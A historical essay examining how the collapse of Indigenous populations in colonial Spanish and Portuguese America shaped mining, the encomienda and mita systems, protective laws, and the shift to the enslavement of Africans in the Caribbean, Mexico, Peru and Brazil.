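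The effect appears only after Sellars and Alix-Garcia adjust for soil, altitude, distance from Mexico City and other differences. Before those adjustments, about 25.5 percent of people lived on estates in the half of municipalities with the steepest losses, and 25.6 percent in the other half. The estimate that uses weather data from tree rings is also more than three times the one without them. The outcome dates from 250 years after the collapse, when railroads and new land laws had already let estates seize millions more hectares, and the link with the earlier deaths is strongest near the railroads. The study is good evidence that depopulation made later land grabs easier, but weaker evidence about how many people worked on haciendas in 1600.

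Haciendas often used debt to keep workers. A family that moved onto an estate and took an advance could not leave until it had repaid the money. This seems hard to reconcile with Mexico's high wages, because scarce workers should have been able to refuse such terms. Monteiro notes that some historians instead see the debts as credit that workers could bargain for because wages alone would not attract them. Both accounts may be true of different estates, since an advance that attracted a worker could later keep him from leaving.

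### Gold on Hispaniola

The claim that the deaths ruined mining fits Hispaniola best. The settlers needed Taíno workers to dig for gold and to feed the miners, and they lost both kinds of labor. After his first distribution of workers in 1505, Nicolás de Ovando, the governor who had arrived in 1502, was already asking the crown for permission to raid what he called "useless islands nearby" and bring back their people. By 1515 raiders were taking captives along the coasts of Central and South America. In 1516 alone, eight slaving fleets left San Juan, Puerto Rico, and some captured hundreds of people.

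The raids did not solve the labor shortage. Some slavers made large profits, but the captives died in great numbers once they were in a new disease environment. By 1530 Indigenous labor no longer mattered much on Hispaniola. Colonists had turned to sugar, and only about 200 Indigenous people worked at the island's 18 largest mills, where most workers were enslaved Africans.

The gold was also running out, so the loss of workers was not the only cause of the mines' decline. Abad and Maurer write that the Spaniards exhausted the islands' deposits before Columbus died in 1506. That date is too early for Hispaniola, because settlers were still sending Taíno to the mines in the 1510s. Poorer ore takes more labor for each ounce of gold, so the two shortages would have made each other worse.

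Nicaragua also lost people to demand for workers elsewhere. According to Abad and Maurer, ship records indicate that slavers carried at least 99,000 captives from there to Panama between 1530 and 1536. In 1548 a new governor, Alonso López de Cerrato, took office with orders to end Indigenous slavery in the region. He found that slavery had mostly disappeared already, and a survey counted only 11,343 tributary households in Nicaragua.

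### Silver in Mexico: Borah against Bakewell

Woodrow Borah, who worked with Sherburne Cook on the high population estimates for Mexico, argued in *New Spain's Century of Depression* (1951) that the deaths damaged the whole colonial economy. In his account, the Spanish population kept growing while the Indigenous people who fed it and worked for it were dying. After the epidemic of 1576, food and labor ran short, and the economy shrank and stayed depressed for about a hundred years. Borah also argued that these shortages produced the haciendas and debt labor.

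If he was right about the mines, silver output should have fallen soon after 1576. Peter Bakewell checked this against the records of Zacatecas, the great silver district of northern Mexico, in *Silver Mining and Society in Colonial Mexico* (1971). He found that output kept rising for roughly half a century after the epidemic, then slumped in the 1630s. He blamed the slump mainly on a shortage of mercury, which the crown was sending to Peru instead.

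Mercury mattered because of a new way of refining silver. At first, miners smelted their ore in furnaces, which used a lot of fuel and was profitable only when the ore was rich. In 1554 refiners in Mexico introduced amalgamation. They crushed the ore to powder, mixed it with water, salt and mercury, and spread it over a paved yard, or patio. Over several weeks, the mercury bonded with the silver. The refiners then washed away the waste and heated the rest to evaporate the mercury, leaving the silver. This made poor ore worth mining, but a mine with plenty of workers could now stop for lack of mercury.

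Zacatecas was also unusual because it had few local workers to lose. The area had almost no settled population when the Spanish found silver there in 1546, and encomenderos farther south did not want to send their people hundreds of miles to work in someone else's mine. Those who did send workers charged at least as much as free workers earned. Attempts to impose a labor draft in the north failed. Mine owners relied mostly on free migrants, who worked all year and learned the trade, while encomienda workers served short shifts. Free miners also kept part of any ore they dug beyond a fixed quota, so they had a reason to look for the best ore and dig it quickly.

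These arrangements only moved workers, since every migrant who went to Zacatecas left a village or farm elsewhere. The mines could keep growing because they needed only a small part of a population that still numbered in the millions, and because silver was valuable enough for them to outbid maize farms for scarce workers. The shortage was therefore worse on farms and in encomiendas than in the mines.

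Borah's view of the wider economy is harder to judge, because a colony's total output can shrink while output per person grows. If half the population dies and production falls by 30 percent, each survivor produces 40 percent more than before. *Growth under Extractive Institutions* (Arroyo Abad and van Zanden, 2016) estimates output per person in colonial Mexico and Peru and finds dynamic economies, with rising real wages, growing towns and active silver mines. These findings count against the idea that the survivors lived through a century of general misery, but total production could still have fallen. Bakewell's evidence damages Borah's account more, since it shows that the colony's most valuable industry kept growing during the decades when the lack of workers should have hurt it most.

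### Potosí

Potosí had a much larger population around it than Zacatecas, and the colonial government was willing to force people to go there. The Spanish began mining its silver in 1545, and over the next 25 years they used up much of the richest ore near the surface. In the 1570s the viceroy, Toledo, set up the mita and promoted amalgamation, using mercury from Huancavelica in Peru. Output rose several times over and peaked in the early 1590s. By Cook's estimates, Peru's Indigenous population fell by about half between 1570 and 1620, so silver production boomed for two decades while the population that supplied the workers shrank.

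Abad and Maurer argue that the state could have left mine owners to hire their own workers, as happened in northern Mexico. But the mines were getting deeper and more dangerous, few local people wanted the work, and the crown did not want to risk its silver revenue, so it relied on the draft. Each man worked one week in three, so around 4,500 of the 13,500 men drafted each year were on duty at any time. Their wages barely covered their food, and overseers often beat men who missed their quotas.

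A fixed labor draft falls harder on each survivor as people die. If a village with 700 men had to send 100 a year, each man would go about once in seven years. If half the men died and officials left the quota alone, each survivor would have to go every three and a half years. This gave survivors a strong reason to move to another community, even though moving meant giving up the right to farm land at home. Migration to escape the draft was common by 1590, less than twenty years after the draft began. Officials also noticed that some communities seemed to have oddly few boys, because parents were baptizing their sons as girls.

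Other men bought their way out. Mine owners called them "silver Indians" or "Indians in the pocket" because the owners received money instead of workers. By 1610 a quarter of the men in the Potosí draft paid cash to avoid it, another 5.1 percent paid for part of their service, and 8.6 percent failed to appear. Only about 61 percent served their full turn. An employer could use the money to hire a free worker, so the draft still benefited him when the draftee stayed home. Part of the mita had in effect become a tax that villages paid to mine owners.

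Whole provinces also negotiated exemptions. Parinacochas was rich enough to pay higher tribute instead, and Tarma won its exemption in the 1750s by helping the Spanish catch the leader of a rebellion. People in Jauja refused to go, and held out even after the Spanish jailed their chief, until they had a permanent exemption.

The official labor draft at Potosí, the mita, fell to about 4,000 men a year by the end of the seventeenth century. Silver output had also been falling for decades by then, partly because the ore was getting poorer, so the shrinking draft cannot explain the whole decline. Even in 1603, when the draft was thirty years old, draftees made up only 22 percent of the workforce at Potosí. By the late colonial period, more than 70 percent of mine workers in Spanish America were free laborers, and the mita had nearly fallen out of use when the Spanish parliament abolished it in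 1812.

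## Why did colonizers not protect the workers they depended on?

Colonists knew how much they needed Indigenous workers well before the mines and farms ran short of labor. Several said so in letters and petitions to the king while the deaths continued.

### What the colonists knew

In 1505 Columbus wrote that the Indians of Hispaniola were "its very wealth," because they grew the settlers' food, dug their gold and did nearly all their other work. Abad and Maurer open their study of forced labor with this statement, which Las Casas copied into his history. Columbus was back in Spain and wanted King Ferdinand to restore his offices and income. He claimed that six in seven of the island's people had died of ill treatment and hunger since he left, and that this was costing a great deal of revenue. The proportion is unreliable, since he was far away and was claiming damages. But he plainly understood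 the link between workers and income, because he was entitled to a tenth of the gold. Las Casas remarked that Columbus was really mourning the loss of this tenth.

In 1518 Bernardino de Manzanedo, one of the Jeronymite friars who governed Hispaniola, reported to the king the argument for freeing the Taíno (letter translated in National Humanities Center, 2006). Its supporters said that if the Taíno were free, their numbers would grow within a few years and the king would have more valuable subjects. Otherwise they would die out, at a serious loss to the crown. Supporters called the daily fall in their numbers "an unmistakable warning."

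In a 1544 report on Cuba, the bishop of Santiago also stressed that the settlers depended on Indigenous people, but he used this to argue against freeing them. If the crown freed them, he wrote, most of the island's towns would have few settlers left within two years, and the governor, clergy and officials "would all leave." He admitted that Spaniards had treated Indigenous people very badly in the past, but said the settlers now treated them better because they needed them as workers, and because those who were treated harshly hanged themselves or let themselves die. This is some evidence that a shortage of workers can make employers more careful. However, the bishop was defending forced labor, and the improvement he described came more than thirty years after the Spanish conquest of Cuba began.

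In *Historia de las Indias*, Las Casas described settlers on Hispaniola who regretted the deaths only because they left the mines and other businesses short of workers, and who treated the survivors no more gently. He could remember only one Spaniard who pitied the Indigenous people whose labor he lived off. Las Casas had held an encomienda in Cuba himself. He tried to treat his workers mildly, according to the extract published by Virginia Tech, but he sent them to the fields and gold mines as other settlers did until he gave up his grant in 1514.

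Many of Cuba's settlers had come from Hispaniola and seen what happened there, so they had a warning that Hispaniola's settlers had lacked. Las Casas concluded that Cuba would soon be destroyed in the same way and decided to tell the king, but other settlers who could see the same thing kept mining.

### What an encomendero gained from overwork

An employer has little reason to protect workers he expects to lose anyway. Suppose an encomendero can work his people hard and get 100 pesos' worth of gold in the first year, but half of them die every three years and his income falls with their number. If he demands less, they survive and produce 60 pesos' worth every year.

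| Years he holds the grant | Total from overwork (pesos) | Total from moderate work (pesos) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 |
| 4 | 292 | 240 |
| 6 | 364 | 360 |
| 7 | 389 | 420 |
| 15 | 470 | 900 |

Overwork pays more for the first six years, and after that moderate work pays far more. These numbers are invented, but how long a colonist expected to keep his grant did matter. *The encomienda and the optimizing imperialist* (Batchelder and Sanchez, 2012) reports that the first grants in a new colony usually lasted three to five years. On Hispaniola, officials distributed workers in 1505, 1510 and 1514.

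An encomendero could not sell or mortgage his grant, and in practice nobody held him responsible for how many people were still alive when it ended. Batchelder and Sanchez contrast him with a slave owner, who loses part of the value of his property when he ruins a worker's health. In theory, the next holder of the grant could have paid the current one to treat the workers better. But the current holder often did not know who the next holder would be, and the deal would have been hard to enforce.

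A colonist could also lose his grant without warning. Ovando, who governed Hispaniola until 1509, kept order by watching for troublemakers and sending them to Castile. When ships were about to leave, he would invite such a man to dinner, ask him which ship he wanted to take, and pay his fare if necessary. Las Casas, who was living on the island, said that some settlers would rather have died than go home poor, and that they behaved well for fear of losing their workers.

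This kind of uncertainty can have the same effect as a short term. If the encomendero in the example has a 20 percent chance of losing his grant each year, he can expect about 300 pesos in total from moderate work and 274 from overwork. If the chance rises to 30 percent, he can expect 200 from moderate work and 225 from overwork. Manzanedo made a related point in 1518 when he passed on the settlers' request for enslaved Africans. He thought settlers would settle more firmly once they had property that nobody could take from them.

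Ovando even broke up the arrangements that gave some Spaniards a longer-term interest in their workers. Franciscan friars had pressed him to make settlers marry the Taíno noblewomen they lived with, and the husbands expected to share in their wives' authority over whole communities. As soon as the couples had married, Ovando gave the wives' people to other Spaniards and assigned the husbands workers elsewhere. Las Casas heard that Ovando feared the husbands would become too powerful. Las Casas thought the Taíno would have lived longer under their own noblewomen, even if the husbands were bad men.

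Settlers also competed for the same people. An encomendero who let his workers rest bore the whole cost in lost gold, while the benefit might go to whoever received them in the next distribution. Demand for grants kept growing because the crown and its governors used workers as pay. Ovando gave the judge Ayllón 400 or 500 people, and men who had served Ferdinand in Naples asked him for grants of 200 to settle his unpaid debts. In Virginia Tech's extract from Las Casas, a royal official in Cuba received 300 people and drove them so hard that nine tenths were gone within three months.

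Many settlers had come to make money quickly and leave. Las Casas knew of a husband and wife on Hispaniola who would beat Taíno workers for not sweating. The husband did this in the fields, and the wife did it where the women grated roots for bread. Las Casas later watched the couple sail for Castile with their children and their gold, on a ship that sank.

Debt made it harder for miners to slow down. They brought 500 to 1,000 pesos of gold to the smelter, where the king took a fifth and creditors usually took the rest. Some miners went from the smelter to jail. A man who owed money at the next smelting could not easily accept less gold now in return for more workers later.

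Las Casas believed that the miners would have done better to mine slowly and feed the Taíno properly so that they lasted longer. He also wrote that settlers who put their workers to farming prospered more than those who sent them to the mines. He saw the miners' debts as God's punishment, which may have made him notice the failures more than the successes. But the incentives in the example depend only on what a settler expected to earn, and most settlers evidently expected to do well from gold.

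Grants on the mainland later lasted for two lives, the holder's and one heir's, which should have given holders less reason to overwork their workers. Abad and Maurer judge that abuse under the mainland encomienda was somewhat less severe than in the Caribbean. But by then the crown was also regulating tribute more closely, and the much larger populations of Mexico and Peru could feed the colonists more easily, so longer grants are only one possible reason for the difference.

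### Why the crown kept the grants temporary

Conquistadors in every new colony asked the crown to let them enslave the Indigenous people or at least hold their encomiendas permanently, and some offered substantial payments in return. The crown refused each time, which seems odd, because permanent owners would have had more reason to keep workers alive and paying.

Yeager (1995), in *Encomienda or Slavery?*, argues that this policy caused losses for the crown. Colonists could not freely trade their grants or leave them to their heirs, so they had an incentive to use up the workers faster. They also could not move workers freely, so many workers stayed in places where their labor earned little. Yeager thinks the crown accepted these losses to secure its own rule and because it objected to slavery on ideological grounds.

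The crown's concern for security is easy to believe, since permanent grants could have created a hereditary nobility an ocean away from the king. Its objection to slavery is less convincing as a general principle, because the crown licensed the trade in enslaved Africans and for decades allowed colonists to enslave Indigenous people captured in war. *Government, taxation, coercion, and ideology* (1998), a comment on Yeager's article in the same journal, also questions whether the crown chose the encomienda to satisfy a bias against slavery, and finds conceptual and empirical weaknesses in his analysis.

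Batchelder and Sanchez argue, more surprisingly, that the crown gained from the destruction. The crown had to defend its colonies against other European powers, and protecting wealth cost more in the Americas than in Spain. A living workforce was wealth that rivals could seize and that was harder to ship home than gold. A crown that wanted to become as rich as possible would therefore encourage colonists to turn labor into gold quickly, which temporary grants gave them a reason to do. This would explain why the crown introduced the same destructive arrangement in one new colony after another for more than two centuries.

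The theory fits the pattern, but so does the crown's fear of a powerful nobility, and that explanation doesn't require the crown to have wanted workers to die. Batchelder and Sanchez assume that the crown maximized its wealth, so their account does not show that any king reasoned this way. The crown's own advisers told it that the deaths would cost it money.

The Spanish court may have been paying little attention during the worst years on Hispaniola. Queen Isabella died in 1504, and Castile had no settled ruler until Ferdinand returned from Naples in 1507. Las Casas writes that the talk at court was then all about how much gold was arriving, and that nobody asked how many people had died to produce it. Columbus had warned Ferdinand, but Las Casas could not tell whether the king had disbelieved him, failed to understand or not cared.

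### Captives from other islands

Colonists could also replace the dead. Las Casas wrote, in a passage excerpted by the National Humanities Center, that once the settlers on Hispaniola realized the loss of the Taíno would hurt them, they decided to bring in people from other islands to keep the mines going. They told Ferdinand that the people of the Bahamas, whom the Spanish called Lucayos, were idle at home and would never become Christians there. He allowed them to raid the islands.

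Ten or twelve settlers would pool 10,000 to 12,000 pesos, buy two or three ships and hire 50 or 60 men. Some early crews told the islanders they would take them to see their dead relatives. Later crews attacked at night or in the open. They packed the captives below deck with too little water, and Las Casas estimated that a quarter to a third died on each voyage. On Hispaniola, the partners divided the survivors into lots without regard to families and could transfer a captive for no more than four pesos.

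Las Casas put the number of captives at more than 40,000 in the first four or five years, and the Italian chronicler Peter Martyr gave a similar figure. Las Casas's total of more than a million over ten years is not credible, because by his own count the Lucayos lived on only 40 or 50 islands.

Cheap replacements can make overwork more profitable than moderate work, even for someone who will keep his workers forever. Suppose the encomendero in the earlier example has 100 workers who each produce one peso a year under the harsh regime. About 21 of them die each year. If he can replace each one for less than about 1.9 pesos, or nearly two years of a worker's output, he earns more than the 60 pesos a year he would get from moderate work.

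The captives were probably cheaper than that. Las Casas reports that the island's smelters handled about 450,000 pesos of gold a year in this period. With 60,000 Taíno on the island in 1508, that is 7.5 pesos per person, including children and people who grew food. A captive at four pesos would have cost about half a year of this average output, although the buyer also had to feed him.

Las Casas thought so many captives died partly because they were cheap. He wrote that owners would have treated them better out of self-interest if they had cost more. But after Spaniards found pearls off the island of Cubagua, near the coast of what is now Venezuela, demand for Lucayos as divers raised their price to 100 to 150 pesos each. The work still killed nearly all of them within a few years, presumably because a diver could bring up enough pearls to repay his price before he died.

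A merchant named Pedro de Isla later paid for a ship to search the Bahamas for survivors so that he could settle them in a village of their own. His crew searched for three years and found eleven people.

### The protective laws

The campaign for legal protection began in December 1511, when the Dominican friar Antonio de Montesinos told the leading settlers of Santo Domingo, the capital of Hispaniola, in a sermon that they were living in mortal sin because of their cruelty to the Taíno. Governor Diego Columbus, son of Christopher, went with the royal officials to the friars' house that afternoon to demand a retraction. They argued that the king had given them their workers, and they threatened to send the friars back to Spain.

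According to *Historia de las Indias*, the next Sunday Montesinos repeated everything he had said and added that the friars would no longer hear the settlers' confessions. The settlers wrote to King Ferdinand that the friars wanted to take away his authority and his revenue. Ferdinand at first sided with the settlers and complained to the head of the Dominicans in Castile.

The dispute led Ferdinand to call together theologians and lawyers, and their advice produced the Laws of Burgos in December 1512. The laws limited work in the gold mines to five months at a time, followed by forty days of rest. They required encomenderos to provide food, hammocks and religious teaching, and barred them from beating their workers or sending women to the mines after the fourth month of pregnancy. Amendments in 1513 restricted the work of children and married women.

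The same laws required encomenderos to keep at least a third of their people mining gold. They also ordered settlers to move the Taíno into new houses near the Spaniards' estates and burn the old ones, which would have helped infections spread. Each town was supposed to have two inspectors, but they could hold workers of their own, so they had the same reasons to tolerate abuse as the men they inspected. The Taíno population kept falling, and Abad and Maurer conclude that the laws failed to stop settlers from effectively enslaving them.

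Later rules also left gaps. In 1530 the crown forbade colonists to enslave Indigenous people directly, but colonists could still buy slaves from Indigenous rulers. Slavers shipped captives from Nicaragua to Panama, most of them after this ban.

The New Laws of 1542 banned Indigenous slavery altogether. They also prohibited new encomiendas, ordered that existing ones end when their holders died, and took grants away from royal officials and clergy. Encomenderos in Peru rebelled, and officials in New Spain suspended the most unpopular provisions before they could cause a similar revolt. In 1545 Emperor Charles V, who was also king of Spain, withdrew the rule that ended encomiendas at the holder's death.

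The ban on slavery lasted, and an official determined to enforce it could improve conditions for Indigenous people. When Cerrato governed Central America, freed slaves founded their own communities, often under the protection of clergy. Tribute fell substantially, more people received wages for their work, and Indigenous people's complaints to Spanish officials described less severe abuse. But most of the people slavers had taken from Nicaragua were already gone.

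Batchelder and Sanchez find that protection came late in colony after colony. At first the crown let encomenderos use people almost as they liked. It then restricted the most dangerous work, such as mining and carrying loads, and finally banned personal service under the encomienda. In the Caribbean, it excused most survivors from tribute only when too few remained to be worth taxing.

Even perfect enforcement would not have stopped the epidemics. Nobody in the sixteenth century knew what caused smallpox or *cocoliztli*, and Europeans had no smallpox vaccine until the 1790s. The first great *cocoliztli* epidemic began three years after the New Laws. Officials who wanted to save people could still have lowered their tribute, made sure they had time to plant, and left them where they lived, but colonial governments often did the opposite.

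The colonial chronicle *Historia eclesiástica indiana* suggests that the surest protection was to live beyond the colonists' reach. It describes how Enrique, a Taíno leader, took refuge with his followers in the mountains of Hispaniola and later made peace with the Spanish. According to the chronicle, they died out less than eight years after the peace, but would have survived and multiplied if they had stayed in the mountains.

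## Did the deaths drive Spain and Portugal to enslave Africans?

Portuguese merchants were buying people in West Africa half a century before Columbus crossed the Atlantic, so the deaths in the Americas did not start the European trade in enslaved Africans. The deaths may still explain why the trade turned to the Americas and grew so large there. If so, the places that lost the most Indigenous workers should have imported the most Africans, and imports should have risen soon after the losses.

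### Slavery in Portugal and on Madeira

The first cargo of captives from Africa reached Lisbon in 1441. The historian Stuart Schwartz reports in *Segredos Internos*, a study of sugar plantations in Bahia, northeastern Brazil, that traders had brought more than a thousand Africans to Portugal by about 1448. In 1551 nearly 10,000 of Lisbon's 100,000 inhabitants were slaves. Most slaves in Portugal did housework or practiced urban trades, but sugar growers in the south and on the Atlantic island of Madeira put captives to work in the fields.

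Nobody lived on Madeira when the Portuguese began to settle it in the 1420s, so growers had to bring in workers even though no local population had died. For decades they relied heavily on Guanches, the Indigenous people of the Canary Islands, until the crown restricted Guanche labor in 1490 and 1505. They also brought in Africans. Madeira's sugar output rose from about 300 tonnes a year in the early 1470s to more than 3,000 tonnes in the first decade of the 1500s. By the time colonists planted sugar in the Americas, they knew how to produce it with enslaved Africans, and Portuguese merchants could supply the captives.

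Herbert Klein argues in *The Atlantic Slave Trade to 1650* that the trade developed independently of sugar. During its first 160 years, he writes, it responded to many other sources of demand, including the use of Africans as household slaves in Europe and Spanish America.

### Hispaniola and the license of 1518

Africans probably first reached Hispaniola with Governor Ovando's fleet in 1502, according to Monteiro. Most of the early arrivals came from Spain or Portugal, where they had learned the language and often a trade. They worked mainly as servants, artisans and soldiers. Ovando soon asked the crown to stop sending them because they ran away and joined the Taíno. A labor shortage can hardly explain these arrivals, since the settlers still had a large Taíno population to exploit.

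The deaths are a better explanation for the permits of 1510. In January King Ferdinand authorized a shipment of 50 slaves for the gold mines, and he soon allowed about 200 more. In the previous two years, the number of Taíno had fallen by more than two fifths.

In 1518 several people asked the crown for many more Africans, including Manzanedo, the friar who passed on the settlers' request, and Alonso de Zuazo, a judge on Hispaniola. Zuazo recommended Africans as strong workers and thought the Taíno fit only for light tasks, such as tending garden plots. Hunger and forced labor had already weakened the Taíno he was judging.

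Las Casas made a similar request when he proposed, in his plans to free Indigenous people, that settlers who gave up their workers be allowed to import slaves. He wrote in his history that he regretted this once he learned that the Portuguese had enslaved Africans as unjustly as the Spanish had enslaved Indigenous people. He was not sure that his ignorance would excuse him before God. Nobody printed the history until 1875, so his change of mind had little influence. The crown had been authorizing shipments for years before he asked, so he did not start the American slave trade, as some writers have claimed.

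In August 1518 the new king, Charles, gave one of his courtiers, Laurent de Gouvenot, a license to ship 4,000 Africans to the Caribbean. According to Las Casas, officials in Seville had suggested that number as enough for Hispaniola, Puerto Rico, Cuba and Jamaica. Gouvenot sold the license to merchants for 25,000 ducats. That added more than 6 ducats per captive to the costs of purchase and transport, and the merchants charged shippers still more.

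The license came about four months before the smallpox outbreak of December 1518, so smallpox cannot have caused it. Most of the Taíno had died by then. The epidemic killed many of the remaining workers while the merchants were still selling the permits.

Settlers were also moving from gold to sugar. Around 1530 the 18 largest mills on Hispaniola had 1,870 African slaves and 427 Spanish wage earners, and both groups outnumbered the Indigenous workers. In 1530 officials in San Juan, Puerto Rico, listed 1,998 Black people, 751 enslaved Indigenous people and 333 Indigenous servants whose holders could not legally sell them.

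The mills needed far fewer people than the about 26,000 Taíno whom officials had shared out in 1514. Even counting Africans who worked elsewhere on the island, the new labor force was much smaller than the old one. Las Casas recalled that settlers used to joke that an African would never die unless someone hanged him. He wrote that once the mills opened, Africans died in large numbers from the work and from drinks made with cane syrup.

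### The asientos and the size of the trade

For most of the sixteenth century, the Spanish crown sold licenses for limited numbers of captives. In 1595 it gave a Portuguese merchant, Pedro Gomes Reynel, the first large asiento. He agreed to ship 4,250 Africans a year for nine years and to pay the crown 900,000 ducats. Portuguese merchants dominated the supply until Portugal broke away from Spanish rule in 1640. The main port of arrival was Cartagena, in what is now Colombia. David Wheat's *The First Great Waves* (2011) uses port records of 487 ships that landed nearly 80,000 captives there between 1570 and 1640.

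Official records leave out many captives because captains smuggled them to avoid taxes and limits. Borucki, Eltis and Wheat estimate in *Notes on the Estimates of the Intra-American Slave Trade to the Spanish Americas* that before 1641 a ship from Africa carried about two and a quarter captives for each one its captain declared. They apply the same ratio to ships sailing from Brazil to Buenos Aires. Captains on 166 of these voyages declared 12,847 people, so the true number was probably nearly 29,000.

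Spanish colonists later bought many captives from rival empires. Borucki and colleagues estimate that 566,000 people reached Spanish America from other European colonies, such as British Jamaica and Dutch Curaçao, mostly between 1661 and 1800. This was over a quarter of all Africans whom traders brought to Spanish America, which implies a total of about two million.

The timing of the Atlantic trade as a whole is hard to explain by the sixteenth-century deaths alone. *Estimating conditional probabilities of historical migrations in the transatlantic slave trade* (2020), citing the SlaveVoyages database of individual voyages, reports that more than 12.5 million people boarded ships between 1514 and 1866. By the database's estimates, about 280,000 of them, or 2 percent, left Africa before 1601. More than half left in the eighteenth century, when the Indigenous population of New Spain had been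 growing again for decades.

DNA from people living around the Caribbean fits these dates. Stretches of African DNA get shorter with each generation after they enter a population, so their lengths indicate roughly when they arrived. *Reconstructing the Population Genetic History of the Caribbean* (2013) used this to identify two main waves of African ancestry about eight generations, or 240 years, apart. That gap matches the time between the start of the trade and its peak at the end of the eighteenth century.

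The early deaths could still have mattered in the eighteenth century, because they left much fertile land with few people on it. David Eltis writes in *The Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* that by 1820 nearly four Africans had crossed the Atlantic for every European. He describes the trade as the main source of new people for the Americas after the Indigenous population collapsed.

### Where Spanish colonists bought Africans

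Evidence from the mainland partly supports the idea that the deaths created demand for enslaved Africans. Abad and Maurer write that slavery took hold in coastal areas, where the population had fallen most. Peru had about 100,000 slaves by the mid-1600s, mostly in cities near the Pacific and in coastal valleys that produced sugar and wine. Slaves made up about half of Lima's population. By 1686, slaves outnumbered the remaining Indigenous people in the province of Cartagena.

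New Spain received about 40 percent of the Africans whom traders brought to Spanish America in the first century after the conquest. Its slave population peaked at about 35,000 in the mid-1600s, when the Indigenous population was near its lowest point, and fell as that population recovered. Even at the peak, slaves made up less than 2 percent of the colony's people. Employers mostly dealt with the labor shortage by hiring Indigenous survivors.

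The Spanish Caribbean is a strong counterexample. Its islands had lost almost all their Indigenous workers, yet they took only about 3 percent of the slaves shipped to the Americas between 1521 and 1750. The islands' sugar mills had lost their markets to Mexico and Brazil, so most settlers had nothing to sell that would pay for more workers. A historian quoted by Abad and Maurer says that Cuba and its neighbors lacked slaves because they did not need them. The islands imported large numbers of slaves only when sugar boomed again in the late eighteenth century, about 250 years after the Taíno population had collapsed.

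Potosí is a different kind of exception, since it had plenty of silver to pay for slaves. In the early 1560s, before the mita, its mine owners were short of workers and tried buying Africans. But the crown limited slave imports, and prices were high. According to Abad and Maurer, Africans also died in the highland mines at much higher rates than Indigenous workers did.

Potosí's labor shortage came less from deaths than from people refusing to work for lower pay and a smaller share of the metal as the best ore ran out. Monteiro cites an estimate that 20,000 Indigenous people lived in the town in 1561, but only 300 worked in the mines. The crown could force people from the surrounding provinces to work, so the mine owners did not have to rely on enslaved Africans.

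Mexican mine owners faced a similar calculation. In the early 1600s, an adult male slave cost roughly three to five years of a free worker's wages. Slaves also needed more supervision than free miners, who kept part of the ore they dug. Around 1600, Africans made up only 6 percent of the mining workforce at Zacatecas and 10 percent at Parral. They were far more important in the gold mines of New Granada, now Colombia, where Indigenous people resisted Spanish rule so fiercely that mine owners could not get local workers.

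### The sugar mills of Bahia

In Brazil, the Portuguese first obtained Indigenous labor by trade. For about thirty years after 1500, they bartered for brazilwood, a tree used to make red dye (Bucciferro 2013, *Natives, Africans, and the Population of Brazil, 1545-1850*). Sugar needed far more regular work, and settlers began to enslave the people who lived along the coast.

Some planters wanted enslaved Africans from the start. In 1542, twenty years before the great epidemics in Bahia, Duarte Coelho, who governed Pernambuco to the north, asked the king for permission to import them. Still, for decades most slaves in Brazil were Indigenous. In a history of the colony published in 1576, Pero de Magalhães Gândavo claimed that many settlers owned 200 or 300 slaves or more, and the great majority of them were Indigenous.

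Planters kept using Indigenous labor after the smallpox and measles of 1562 and 1563 because they could bring in more captives from the interior. In 1570 the crown passed its first law against enslaving Indigenous people in Brazil, with exceptions that included captives taken in a "just war," but mill owners found ways around it. *O Brasil Colonial, c. 1580-1750* notes that they could still get large numbers of cheap Indigenous workers, but it dates the start of a regular slave trade from Angola and Guinea to the same period.

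Engenho Sergipe, a large mill in Bahia, shifted gradually from Indigenous to African slaves. Its first owner was Mem de Sá, the governor who had gathered Indigenous people into mission villages. According to Schwartz, Africans made up about 7 percent of the mill's slaves in 1572 and 37 percent in 1591. By 1638 all its slaves were Africans or their descendants. Engenho Sergipe was richer than most mills, and poorer planters probably took longer to make the change.

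Around 1570, an African slave in Bahia cost roughly three times as much as an Indigenous one. Planters would pay that much only if they expected to get more work from the African over the years. Suppose an Indigenous slave costs 10 units of money and dies or escapes after two years, while an African costs 30 and works for seven. The planter pays 5 units a year for the Indigenous slave and about 4.3 for the African. If the Indigenous slave instead stays alive and on the plantation for four years, the cost falls to 2.5 units a year, and buying the African no longer makes financial sense.

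The lengths of service in this example are invented, but evidence from New Spain suggests that buyers made this kind of calculation. Indigenous slaves usually sold cheaply there because, according to Monteiro, their owners did not expect them to produce much or live long. Epidemics therefore made Africans more attractive to buyers, even when there were still Indigenous people to capture.

The growth of the sugar industry mattered at least as much as the deaths. *O Brasil Colonial, c. 1580-1750* collects estimates of the number of mills from contemporary accounts.

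| Year | Sugar mills in Brazil |
|---|---|
| 1570 | 60 |
| 1583 | 115 |
| 1612 | 192 |
| 1629 | 350 |

The number nearly doubled in the first thirteen years because sugar prices in Europe were rising and investors had money to lend. Growth sped up again after 1612, when a cheaper mill with three upright rollers came into use.

Most mills had 60 to 80 resident slaves. With 70 at each, the mills of 1570 would have had about 4,200 slaves and those of 1629 about 24,500. Even if everyone at the earlier mills had died, their replacements would have made up only about a sixth of the later workforce. This estimate is rough, because the average number of slaves per mill may have changed and cane growers without mills also owned slaves, but it suggests that most of the Africans at the mills in 1629 were doing work that had not existed in 1570.

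The deaths could still have influenced where planters found these additional workers. If the coastal population had survived, planters would have had many more potential workers nearby.

Saying that Africans simply replaced Indigenous workers can also be misleading. Some histories have explained the change by claiming that Indigenous people were incapable of plantation work. Café História's *Indigenous peoples and the subject of work in colonial Brazil* criticizes this approach for its narrow view of Indigenous people's part in colonial society. Indigenous people had built the first sugar economy, and many kept working on and around the plantations of Bahia, for wages or under compulsion, after most of the slaves were African.

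### The Amazon and São Paulo

Portuguese settlers in the Amazon depended on Indigenous people to paddle their canoes and collect cacao and other forest products. In a 2011 article on epidemics and labor in the region, Rafael Chambouleyron and colleagues found that smallpox outbreaks in the 1660s and 1690s left settlers short of workers and led to requests for African slaves. This is the clearest case in Brazil of people asking for Africans because Indigenous workers had died.

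But these requests brought few enslaved Africans to the Amazon, because settlers there had little money and merchants could sell captives more profitably in Bahia. In 1682 the crown gave a company a monopoly on the region's trade in return for a promise to deliver 10,000 Africans over twenty years. The company delivered very few, and in 1684 settlers in the town of São Luís rebelled against it. Large numbers of Africans arrived only after the crown founded another company in 1755. Meanwhile, colonists sent more expeditions up the rivers to capture or recruit Indigenous people from farther away.

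São Paulo, in the south, was also poor, but its settlers were much better at capturing people. *Transformation of Indigenous Sao Paulo in the Sixteenth Century* describes how the Portuguese there tried several ways of obtaining Indigenous labor. None satisfied them, and all sped up the decline of Indigenous communities, so the settlers relied increasingly on force. Their expeditions traveled hundreds of miles inland, and between 1628 and 1632 they carried off many thousands of people from Jesuit missions in what is now Paraná state.

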